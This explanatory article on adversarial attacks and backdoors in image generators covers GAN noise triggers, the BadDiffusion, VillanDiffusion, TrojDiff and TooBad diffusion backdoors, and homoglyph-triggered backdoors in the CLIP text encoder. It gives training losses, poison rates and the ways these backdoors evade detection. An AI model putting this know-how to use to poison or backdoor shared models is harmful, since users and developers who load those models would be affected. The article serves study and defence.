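# Adversarial attacks and backdoors in generative image models

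## How image generators work and where attackers can reach them

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces pictures, either from random noise alone or guided by a text prompt or another picture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* reported that the company's users alone were making 4 billion images a week. Attackers can make a generator misbehave by altering the prompt or picture it receives, the examples it learns from, or its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it behaves. Some attacks spoil a single image, while others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen signal appears. An attacker's options depend on which parts of the generator they can access.

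### From random numbers to a picture

The older design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A network G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z) in a single pass. A second network, the discriminator D, looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. The two train against each other on one formula:

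min over G, max over D:  E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real image and E means an average over many samples. D raises the value by accepting real images and rejecting generated ones, and G lowers it by producing images that D accepts. In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D's best answer is always ½. After training, G generates images without D. Since z is the only input of a plain GAN, a signal meant to activate hidden behaviour at generation time must be part of z.

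Diffusion models, which have largely displaced GANs, reach a picture gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which most later work builds. Training starts by ruining images in a controlled way. For a training image x_0 and a step number t,

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that shrinks as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings √ᾱ_t falls to about 0.006 at the last one, so almost nothing of the image survives. The formula also allows a jump straight to any step without computing the ones before it, which keeps training cheap.

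A denoising network ε_θ, with weights θ, then learns to say what noise went in:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Each round of training picks an image, a random step and a random ε, mixes them, and adjusts θ to reduce the squared error of the guess. To generate, the model starts from pure noise x_T and walks backwards:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

The bracketed expression removes part of the predicted noise, and σ_t·z adds a little new noise at every step except the last. α_t is the factor for a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t. The loss trains the network only on ordinary Gaussian noise, so an attacker can also train it on a second, altered diffusion process that turns a patterned starting input into an image the attacker chose.

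### One prompt, part by part

Running the denoising process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a compressed space. An image encoder shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers called the latent. The denoising network works only on latents, and an image decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The encoder of Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that grew out of this work, turns a 256 by 256 colour image into a 32 by 32 grid with four channels, reducing 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

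Take the prompt "a cow beside a buffalo". The text encoder first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP for this, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and CLIP reads at most 77 tokens. Meanwhile the generator draws a random latent. At every denoising step the prompt's vectors then act on the latent through cross-attention:

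Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The queries Q come from regions of the half-finished image, and the keys K and values V come from the prompt's vectors (d is the length of a query vector). The product QKᵀ scores how well each region matches each token. The softmax turns each region's scores into shares that sum to one, and the region receives a mixture of the V vectors in those shares. Each token's shares form a map over the image. In *CoCoNO* (2024), a method for choosing better starting noise, the 16-by-16 maps for "cow" and "buffalo" are brightest where each animal stands. Changing one token's vector can therefore alter one object and leave most of the scene unchanged.

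Stable Diffusion also makes each noise prediction twice, once with the prompt's vectors c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s·(ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)),  with s > 1

Here z_t is the noisy latent and s is the guidance scale. Guidance makes images follow prompts more closely, but it amplifies a corrupted prompt vector as much as a clean one. After the last step, the decoder produces the pixels. Some developers also hide a watermark in the image, which a separate program can later decode to check where the image came from.

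Newer models change both the network architecture and the training objective. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) describes diffusion transformers, which replace the convolutional U-Net of earlier denoising networks with a transformer that treats the latent as a sequence of patches. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) scales up a form of flow matching that mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, and trains the network to predict the direction from image to noise, ε − x_0, instead of the noise. The paper's network also lets text and image tokens attend to each other in one joint operation, with no separate cross-attention layers.

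Despite these changes, the division of labour remains the same. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model that reads the user's input, an encoder and decoder for images, and a diffusion transformer between them. Attackers can therefore still target the same places. However, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of work up to mid-2024 by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that most attacks and defences had been tested on Stable Diffusion. A method that depends on CLIP or on separate cross-attention layers needs to be retested before anyone assumes that it works on a current model.

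### Borrowed parts and add-ons

Few people train a generator from nothing. They download one and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of images. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper still. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the correction has only 16,000 weights. It fits in a small file that anyone can share and load on top of the original model.

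Small add-ons can change a model substantially. *FullFlow* (2026) turned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, into models that also produce text from images, by training only LoRA add-ons and light text components on two commodity graphics cards. An attacker can afford the same hardware. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of threats to generative AI by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that people can modify downloaded weights with little outside oversight.

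Developers borrow whole components in the same way. *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image model, uses the image encoder from FLUX.2 and processes prompts with GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), a model for scientific pictures, reuses the image encoder, decoder and diffusion transformer of a public Qwen-Image release. Nothing suggests that any of these parts is compromised, but a flaw in a popular component would carry over to every model that adopts it unchanged, and might well survive some fine-tuning.

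### Perturbations, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail in a chosen way. The classic case concerns a classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. They found the change in one calculation:

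η = δ·sign(∇_x J)

J is the model's error on the image x, ∇_x J measures how the error changes with each pixel, and δ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The attack shifts every pixel by δ in the direction that raises the error.

Why should such tiny steps matter? Suppose that a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. Let there be 100,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, let every weight have size 0.001, and let the attacker move each pixel by 2/255, two of the 255 brightness steps, in the direction of its weight's sign. The score shifts by

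100,000 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

Each pixel contributes at most 0.000008. If the directions were random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.0025, some 300 times smaller than the coordinated shift. The attack is powerful because the changes are coordinated, so ordinary noise is a poor substitute for it. Goodfellow and colleagues found this when they trained networks to read handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, whereas one trained on adversarial digits misread 17.9%.

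The sum is an illustration, though, and probably not the full explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and reports that the networks were *more* non-linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The attack works whether or not the linear explanation is right, and it carries over to generators because text and image encoders also respond smoothly to their inputs. An encoder outputs a vector instead of a label, and an attacker can push that vector towards one of their choice.

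Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. For example, an attacker might post thousands of cat photographs captioned as dogs, which a developer's web crawler then collects. A generator trained on enough of them will start to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The number needed depends heavily on concept sparsity, meaning how few other training images show the concept.

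A careful developer might catch this crude trick. The first training stage of Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, passes its data through eight filters, one of which drops pairs whose image and caption match poorly according to CLIP. That filter is meant to improve data quality in general, and it would do little against a poisoned image that still matches its caption.

Unlike both, a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The trigger may be a character, a phrase or a pattern in the starting noise, and the target is the image, object or style that the attacker wants it to produce. For example, a text encoder with a backdoor may handle every prompt correctly until one contains a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter. It then returns the vectors for a sentence the attacker chose in advance, and the unmodified denoising network generates the image that sentence describes. An attacker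 can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, in which case researchers report the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss function or edit the weights directly.

### Who can reach what

Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, argue that these models are exposed to attack because developers train them on data from open sources and share finished models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Together with ordinary use, these practices give an attacker four points at which to reach a model.

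| The attacker... | Can change | Cannot change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| writes prompts | the vectors that guide the images made from those prompts | the weights, the training data, other users' images |
| supplies a source image | the latent that the image encoder computes from it, and so any edit based on that picture | the weights, or the instructions that someone else gives for the edit |
| publishes training images | what future models learn about certain words, objects or styles, if the images survive collection and filtering | models that have already finished training, the loss, the rest of the data |
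| publishes a model or add-on | any weights in the file, and in their own training runs also the data, the loss and the noising process | what users type, and the output of anyone who does not load the file |

The second position also has defensive uses. A photographer can use the same mathematics as an attacker to perturb a picture before posting it, so that other people's editing tools fail on it.

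The last position is the most powerful, but an attacker who publishes a backdoored model does not control users' prompts. The trigger has to come from a user who types it by accident, a prompt that people copy from one another, or the attacker's own account on a service that runs the model. How much a reported backdoor matters therefore depends partly on who would enter its trigger.

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of the model. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers, who see only the finished images, from gray-box attackers, who can also extract the intermediate results of the denoising steps, and white-box attackers, who have the weights and the code. Someone who can only type prompts into a website may still be a white-box attacker if the site runs an openly published model, because they can download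 a copy and use it to compute the best perturbation. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on one classifier fooled another between 20% and 41% of the time in their tests.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that yield the attacker's intended output. If 1,000 prompts contain the trigger and 930 of the resulting images show the target, the rate is 93%. To decide whether an image shows the target, some researchers use a classifier, others use a threshold on similarity to a reference image, and others use human judges, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

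The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures whether the generator still makes good pictures on clean inputs, meaning inputs without a trigger or perturbation. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, summarises each set of outputs by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

with r for real and g for generated (Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix). Lower is better. FID is useful for comparisons within one paper and treacherous across papers. The model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the images it had trained on and 5.24 against held-out ones, and Peebles and Xie warn that small differences in implementation also move the number. A backdoored model with an FID one point worse than its clean original may have suffered real damage, or none, depending on how the researchers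 measured both.

FID takes no account of the prompt. To measure how well an image matches its prompt, researchers use the CLIP score, the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text. A higher score means a closer match. The two measures can rank models differently. Among the training variants that Esser and colleagues tabulate for one dataset, the one with the highest CLIP score, 0.256, had an FID of 80.41, while another had a better FID, 44.39, but a slightly lower CLIP score, 0.253.

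A backdoored model should produce the attacker's target when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent. Neither attack success rate nor FID is enough to show this alone. A model that draws the target for every prompt has a perfect success rate, but the first user would notice the problem, and an untouched model has an excellent FID without having a backdoor at all. A convincing result therefore needs a high success rate with the trigger. Without the trigger, the target should almost never appear, and the FID and CLIP score should be close to those of the clean original, measured in the same way. Good scores without the trigger are no evidence that a downloaded model is safe, because a test set that lacks the trigger never activates the backdoor.

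## Backdoors triggered through the starting noise

A plain GAN has no input except its random numbers, so the first backdoors in image generators put the trigger there. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, trained one generator G against two discriminators. D compared G's ordinary images with the original training set. D_bd compared the images that G produced from triggered noise, z_bd, with a second set of the attacker's choosing. G tried to maximise

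½·E log D(G(z)) + ½·E log D_bd(G(z_bd))

Salem and colleagues triggered the backdoor by setting the last value of the noise vector to −100. These values normally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no user would draw −100 by chance. In one test, the original dataset was CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) and the attacker's was MNIST (handwritten digits). With ordinary noise, the generator produced photographs with an FID of 8.7, which is 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. With the trigger, it produced digits with an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's.

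### One point in a continuous space

This method changes the whole training procedure, so it cannot corrupt a generator that someone else has already trained. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, removed that restriction. They split the attacker's task into two objectives. Target fidelity means that triggered noise yields the target. Stealth means that ordinary noise still yields images from the original distribution. For a single trigger z* and a single target image y, the backdoored generator G* minimises

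L = L_stealth + λ·‖G*(z*) − y‖²

where λ sets the balance between the two.

Rawat and colleagues built three attacks on this loss. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch, with the ordinary GAN loss as L_stealth. ReD starts from a trained generator G and penalises any difference from G's output on ordinary noise, L_stealth = E‖G*(z) − G(z)‖², so the attacker needs neither the training data nor the training code. ReX uses the same penalty but keeps G's weights fixed and trains only new units added to some of its layers.

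A tester who generates images from such a model will probably never see the target. The noise is continuous, so the chance of drawing exactly z* is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5. On a real computer, which has finite precision, the chance is above zero but too small to matter. Rawat and colleagues proved that if the target images never occur in the original data, a backdoor can be perfectly stealthy only if its triggers have zero probability under normal sampling.

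They also proved a limit on stealth. A neural network is normally a continuous function, so noise very close to z* must give an image close to y. If z* lies where ordinary noise can fall, ordinary sampling therefore has some chance of producing such an image, though the chance can be extremely small. Even if the target appeared whenever all of 128 noise values were positive, that would happen only about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

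Rawat and colleagues then tried to find the backdoors by inspecting outputs. The target was a cartoon of a devil's face. For brute-force inspection, they generated a million images and recorded the one nearest to the target. For optimisation-based inspection, they took a copy of the target and used gradient descent to search for noise that would reproduce it. In their CIFAR-10 results below, the last three columns give squared distances from the target, so a small number means the devil appeared.

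| Generator | FID | Output at the trigger | Nearest of a million images | Nearest found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 51.4 | – | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 54.3 | 1.02 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 2.26 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 0.003 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 0.003 | 1,078 | 363 |

For ReD and ReX, a million images showed almost no sign of a backdoor. The search exposed every attack except ReX, but it used a copy of the target, which a real defender would seldom have. Anyone who inspects the weights can spot ReX, because its new units do not interact with the old ones, which leaves blocks of zeros in the weight matrices.

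That clue was absent when Rawat and colleagues used ReX to hide a stop sign in a larger model, StyleGAN, which generates high-resolution faces. The attack took less than a day on one graphics card, while training StyleGAN reportedly took more than 41 days on the same kind of card. The network grew by about 18%, and the pixel values of ordinary faces shifted by just over 2% on average. The stop sign had visible flaws, but the weights of the expanded layer looked normal, and only a search for the known target still seemed able to find the backdoor.

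### Shifting the diffusion process

A diffusion model reaches its image over many steps, so an attacker cannot simply pull one output towards a target. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, changed the noising process instead. Their attack, BadDiffusion, trains the denoising network on two processes at once. Clean examples follow the usual formula. For poisoned examples, let y be the target and r an image carrying the trigger, for instance a training photograph with a stop sign pasted into one corner. Then

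x'_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

At the start, ᾱ_t is 1 and x'_t is the target. At the last step, ᾱ_t is almost 0 and x'_t is roughly r + ε, the trigger image plus full-strength noise. The reverse process therefore leads from noise containing the trigger to the target.

Subtracting r from both sides gives

x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

This is ordinary diffusion, except that it measures every image from r instead of from zero. The reverse step is ordinary in the same shifted coordinates (leaving out the fresh noise):

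x'_(t−1) − r = (1/√α_t)·(x'_t − r − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε)

The user's software, however, applies the standard step, which contains no r:

x'_(t−1) = (1/√α_t)·(x'_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ)

So the network has to supply the shift through its noise prediction ε_θ. Setting the two expressions for x'_(t−1) equal and solving for ε_θ gives

ε_θ = ε + [(1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1−α_t)]·r = ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)]·r

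where the last step uses 1−α_t = (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t). On clean examples the network learns to predict ε as usual. On poisoned ones it learns to predict ε plus this multiple of r.

For example, a pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, with y = 1, r = −0.5, ᾱ_t = 0.25 and α_t = 0.98, has a noisy value with mean 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−0.5) = 0.25 and standard deviation √0.75 ≈ 0.87. The multiple of r is 0.87/1.99 ≈ 0.44, so the network should predict ε − 0.22. If ε is 0, the pixel's value is 0.25, and the standard step moves it to 0.2576, the mean that the poisoned formula gives for step t−1. A prediction of 0 would have moved it only to 0.2525, a third as far towards the target. Similar corrections at every other step move it the rest of the way.

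### What BadDiffusion achieved

Chou and colleagues took a public model that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The triggers were a grey box and a stop sign, both 14 by 14 pixels, and the five target images included a shoe and a hat. They concluded that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to implant the backdoor in most settings.

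Their measurements suggest that 10% is a safer figure. The triggered outputs' structural similarity to the target, where 1 means an identical picture, averaged 0.27 to 0.65 at a poison rate of 5%, 0.92 to 0.99 at 10%, and at least 0.989 at 20%. At 5%, the backdoor had an effect but did not reliably reproduce the target. Training from scratch for 400 epochs gave near-perfect copies at 5%, but the ordinary images were worse, with an FID of about 18, compared with 8.5 to 9.9 for fine-tuned models with the same trigger and targets.

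On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs and reported success at a 20% poisoning rate. With a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, the mean squared error between output and target fell from 0.385 in the clean model to 0.003. With a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, the error was still 0.066 at 20% and reached 0.001 only at 30%.

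The backdoored CIFAR-10 models also had a better (lower) FID than the original, between 8.1 and 9.9 at a poison rate of 5%, against 14.83. This doesn't show that the backdoor improved the FID, since further training can change it on its own. Testing this requires a control model given the same extra training on clean data. The paper reports an FID of 28.59 for that control and calls it better than the original, but a higher FID is worse. Because of this contradiction, the comparison is little evidence of what caused the improvement.

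The poison rate also means less here than for a crawled dataset. Poisoned examples need their own noising formula and loss, so nobody can plant this backdoor by adding images to someone else's training set. The attacker has to run the fine-tuning and publish the model, and can choose any poison rate. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that attackers keep the rate low so that the model remains useful.

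### The sampler can break the attack

A sampler is the procedure that turns the network's predictions into denoising steps. The original sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Faster samplers, such as DDIM and DPM-Solver, can omit this noise and follow a deterministic path with far fewer steps. BadDiffusion mostly fails with these faster samplers. In one setting, with a stop sign as the trigger and a 10% poison rate, the error relative to the target image was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM. A clean model, which never draws the target, had an error of 0.148.

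Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced the failure to the size of the correction. They generalised the poisoned process to

x'_t = α̂(t)·y + ρ̂(t)·r + β̂(t)·ε

so that it covers other noise schedules, and showed that the multiple of r in the network's prediction must carry a factor 2/(1+ζ). Here ζ is 1 for a sampler that adds fresh noise and 0 for a deterministic one. A deterministic sampler therefore needs twice the correction. For the pixel above, the network should predict about ε − 0.43 instead of ε − 0.22. The attacker has to fix ζ before training, which means guessing how users will run the model.

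With the right factor, a poison rate of about 10% was enough on CIFAR-10 across seven samplers, and the attacker didn't have to modify any of them. VillanDiffusion also worked on latent diffusion models. On CelebA-HQ it needed a poison rate of 20%, and the FID on clean inputs rose by 25% to 85%, an increase not seen with BadDiffusion on the same dataset. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to reduce this increase.

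The choice of sampler also decides whether the simplest defence works. While testing BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that clipping could disable it. At each step, a sampler can compute the clean image that the current prediction implies,

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ)/√ᾱ_t

and clipping forces every pixel of x̂_0 into the valid range from −1 to 1. With the grey box, the hat and a poison rate of 20%, this cut the structural similarity to the target from 1.00 to 0.28 and left the FID practically unchanged.

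They hypothesized that the cause is clipping, which weakens the trigger's influence, and their formula suggests a more specific explanation. At the noisiest step, where √ᾱ_t is about 0.006, the example pixel has an implied clean value of about −40, so clipping it to −1 removes nearly the whole correction. Ordinary images should stay close to the valid range, so clipping should change them little.

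With the doubled correction for a deterministic sampler, the same calculation gives 1.5, and clipping that to 1 changes much less. This may help explain why, when Chou and colleagues applied clipping to VillanDiffusion, the backdoor survived with most samplers and ordinary images became much worse with all but the original one. Clipping is therefore a reasonable precaution against BadDiffusion but a poor one against its successor, VillanDiffusion.

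Adversarial neuron pruning did no better. This defence comes from work on classifiers and assumes that disturbing a backdoored network's weights in the right way will make it collapse towards the attacker's target and so reveal it. Chou and colleagues tried it on BadDiffusion models with poison rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. It sometimes recovered a rough version of the target, but they judged it too unstable to rely on, because doubling the learning rate could ruin the result and in some runs the recovered picture turned black.

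### Other targets and fainter triggers

BadDiffusion can produce only one fixed picture. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, let the attacker choose a whole class of images. Their starting noise is

x_T = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

where δ is the trigger image and γ sets how much randomness remains. They blended a Hello Kitty picture into the noise with γ = 0.6, or put a nearly white square in one corner. The target was a class from the training data (horses, for CIFAR-10), a class from elsewhere (handwritten eights) or a single picture of Mickey Mouse.

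On CIFAR-10 with the original type of sampler, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the outputs as horses with the blended Hello Kitty trigger and 79.3% with the square. The same classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horse photographs, so the blended trigger did about as well as this test can measure. For the handwritten eights, both triggers exceeded 99%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the control that BadDiffusion lacked, giving a model the same amount of fine-tuning on clean data. That model had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81. This is much better evidence than BadDiffusion's that a noise backdoor can leave ordinary images almost unaffected.

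However, TrojDiff is seriously limited in practice because the attacker must both supply the noise and run modified sampling code to activate the backdoor. Its network predicts plain ε even on triggered inputs, so the correction for the trigger has to come from the sampling formula.

The attack works less well when the trigger is too faint or too strong. At γ = 0.9, the trigger was so faint that the network confused triggered noise with clean noise, and the attack success rate for horses fell to 83.4%. At γ = 0.3, too little randomness remained, and traces of Hello Kitty appeared in the images. A completely fixed white square also partly failed, because the network could not turn constant pixels into varied ones and left a grey patch in the corner.

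Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, made the trigger both faint and effective by computing it. Before planting any backdoor, they look for a pattern δ that already pushes the clean model towards the target:

minimise over δ: E ‖a(t)·y + b(t)·ε − M_θ(ε + δ, t)‖²

M_θ(ε + δ, t) is the partly denoised image that the clean model produces at step t from triggered noise, and a(t)·y + b(t)·ε is the target with the amount of noise for that step. The model then has less to learn during fine-tuning with VillanDiffusion's method. The search took about 5 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 2 hours for 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

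TooBad had a much higher attack success rate than VillanDiffusion at low poison rates. At a poison rate of 5%, TooBad succeeded 98% of the time and VillanDiffusion 38%. At 1%, the figures were 93% and 0%. At 10%, they were nearly equal, at 99% and 96%. Three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from a suspect model detected none of the TooBad models.

| Attack | Trigger | Target | Poison rate on CIFAR-10 | Sampler |
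| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadDiffusion | visible patch | one image | 5% reported as enough, 10% for close copies | original; mostly fails on deterministic ones |
| TrojDiff | blended image or patch | a class or one image | no comparable figure | the attacker's modified version |
| VillanDiffusion | visible patch | one image | about 10% | standard ones, if the attacker trained for the right type |
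| TooBad | faint computed pattern | one image | 1% for 93% success, 5% for 98% | tested with fresh noise over 1,000 steps |

TooBad's numbers present a difficulty, though, because they imply that clean and triggered noise overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Truong and Le let the trigger change a fifth of them, about 614, by at most 0.15 each, so the whole shift has a length of at most 0.15·√614 ≈ 3.7. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so clean and triggered noise form two bell curves whose centres are at most 3.7 standard deviations apart.

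To detect 98% of the triggered inputs, a model must treat all noise above a cut-off of about 1.7 as triggered, and almost 5% of ordinary noise also lies above it. No network can separate the two better than this cut-off does. If the stated limits describe the trigger used in the experiments, the model should draw the target in about one of every twenty ordinary images. A buyer would notice that within minutes, and it is hard to reconcile with the good FID that Truong and Le report for clean inputs. Either the trigger was stronger than the limits imply or the backdoor was less stealthy than it seemed.

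### Who supplies the noise?

The main objection to these attacks is that the software normally draws the starting noise itself, so an attacker who has only published a model cannot add a trigger such as a stop sign to it. This objection is strong for text-to-image services.

An attacker has less need to control a GAN's input noise if the random seed is predictable. The seed determines every number that the random number generator produces. Rawat and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows or guesses the seed can calculate, say, the first noise vector in advance and make it the trigger. The attacker can improve the odds by publishing the model with example code that sets the seed. StyleGAN's own example code already set it, for innocent reasons. A user who ran such code unchanged with a backdoored model would get the attacker's target output without anyone tampering with the input.

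The same trick does not work with a visible patch in a diffusion model. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours has 588 values. If the trigger moves each by 0.5, ordinary noise would have to land about 12 standard deviations from its mean to imitate it, and no one could find a seed that does this. An attacker could instead train the network on one exact noise pattern from a known seed, but none of the four diffusion attacks worked this way.

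Inpainting, the repair of damaged or missing parts of a picture, is the better answer to the objection because its input includes a picture from outside. BadDiffusion's poisoned process starts from r + ε, where r is a picture with the trigger on it, so a marked photograph can take the place of marked noise. Chou and colleagues tested this on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, which they damaged with added noise, a missing line or a missing box. A model with a poison rate of 10% repaired the unmarked images and produced the target when the stop sign was present. They reported the same for VillanDiffusion with several samplers.

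An attacker would then only need to get a marked picture into someone else's editing software. However, the tests used tiny images with the trigger intact, and a real photograph may be cropped, resized and compressed before anyone edits it. It is not known whether the backdoor would survive those changes.

Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor can do harm even if nobody triggers it. If a company learned that its generator could produce an illegal image, it might have to shut the generator down and discard other models trained on its output. This is plausible, but the harm comes from the discovery of the backdoor, so an attacker who wanted to cause it would have to make the backdoor public.

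They advise protecting the random number generator and distrusting any supplier who prescribes an unusual noise distribution. A service that draws standard noise from a secret seed blocks the patch triggers, unless it also accepts pictures. It still has to accept prompts, which can also carry triggers.

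## Backdoors in the text encoder

In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network receives the text encoder's vectors but not the prompt itself. A backdoor in the encoder can therefore control the image without any change to the denoising network.

The encoder is also small and easy to replace. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has 123 million weights, about a seventh as many as the denoising network's 860 million, and a user can load a new one without changing anything else. Many generators share the same encoder. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists one version of CLIP as a component of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It also reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a site where people share models and add-ons, had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads.

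Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, note that most applications use a downloaded encoder as it is, so its backdoors don't have to survive further training. The backdoors can also affect applications other than image generation. When the researchers put a backdoored encoder into an image search engine, the triggers made it return pictures close to the attacker's targets.

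### A teacher and a student

Rickrolling the Artist presented the first backdoor attack on the text encoder of an image generator. Its title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's opening example, replacing one Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" in a prompt for a boat on a lake produces a picture of Rick Astley.

The attacker starts with two identical copies of the encoder. The teacher, E, stays frozen, while the attacker trains the student, E*, and later publishes it. Each training round uses two batches of ordinary English captions.

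In the first batch, the attacker inserts the trigger τ into every caption p. The student encodes the result, the teacher encodes the target sentence y, and training brings the two closer together:

L_backdoor = −average over p of cos(E*(p ⊕ τ), E(y))

Here p ⊕ τ is the caption with the trigger in it, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The second batch contains captions q without the trigger, and the student has to encode them as the teacher does:

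L_utility = −average over q of cos(E*(q), E(q))

The total loss is L_utility + β·L_backdoor, where β weights the backdoor loss. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so the utility loss starts at its minimum. Training then moves the embeddings of triggered captions towards the target, while the utility loss penalises changes to the embeddings of other captions.

This procedure needs no images and never runs the denoising network. Struppek and colleagues planted a backdoor in about 100 seconds on one graphics card.

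They also built a version that changes one attribute and keeps the rest of the scene. In this version, the teacher encodes the original caption with one word replaced by, for example, "black and white", so the target differs from caption to caption.

Look-alike characters, called homoglyphs, suit this attack well. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same but have different character codes, so the encoder receives different tokens. English captions almost never contain the Cyrillic letter, which probably also helps the attacker because the two losses then rarely conflict. Emojis, acronyms and whole words can also serve as triggers.

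### The original results and later tests

Struppek and colleagues tested their backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022. Changing one character in the prompt was usually enough to trigger a backdoor, though some images kept traces of the original scene until more characters were changed. Backdoors meant to change an attribute sometimes failed on celebrities with a very distinctive appearance. A single encoder could hold 32 working backdoors, each with its own trigger character, although their measured effect on the prompt vectors was weaker.

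The paper gives no attack success rate because its authors considered success too qualitative to measure that way. Later researchers did measure it, and agree that the attack works but disagree about how much it harms ordinary images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found a success rate of 97.25%, but with severe damage, as FID rose from 19.1 to 72.1. Li and colleagues used ordinary words as triggers and found an average success rate of 90.35%, with FID rising only from 23.8 to 24.8. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, reported a 98% success rate for replacing the whole scene, with almost no change in FID, from 19.7 to 19.8. The gap probably comes from differences in how each team trained the backdoors, so the FID of 72.1 should not count as typical damage from the attack.

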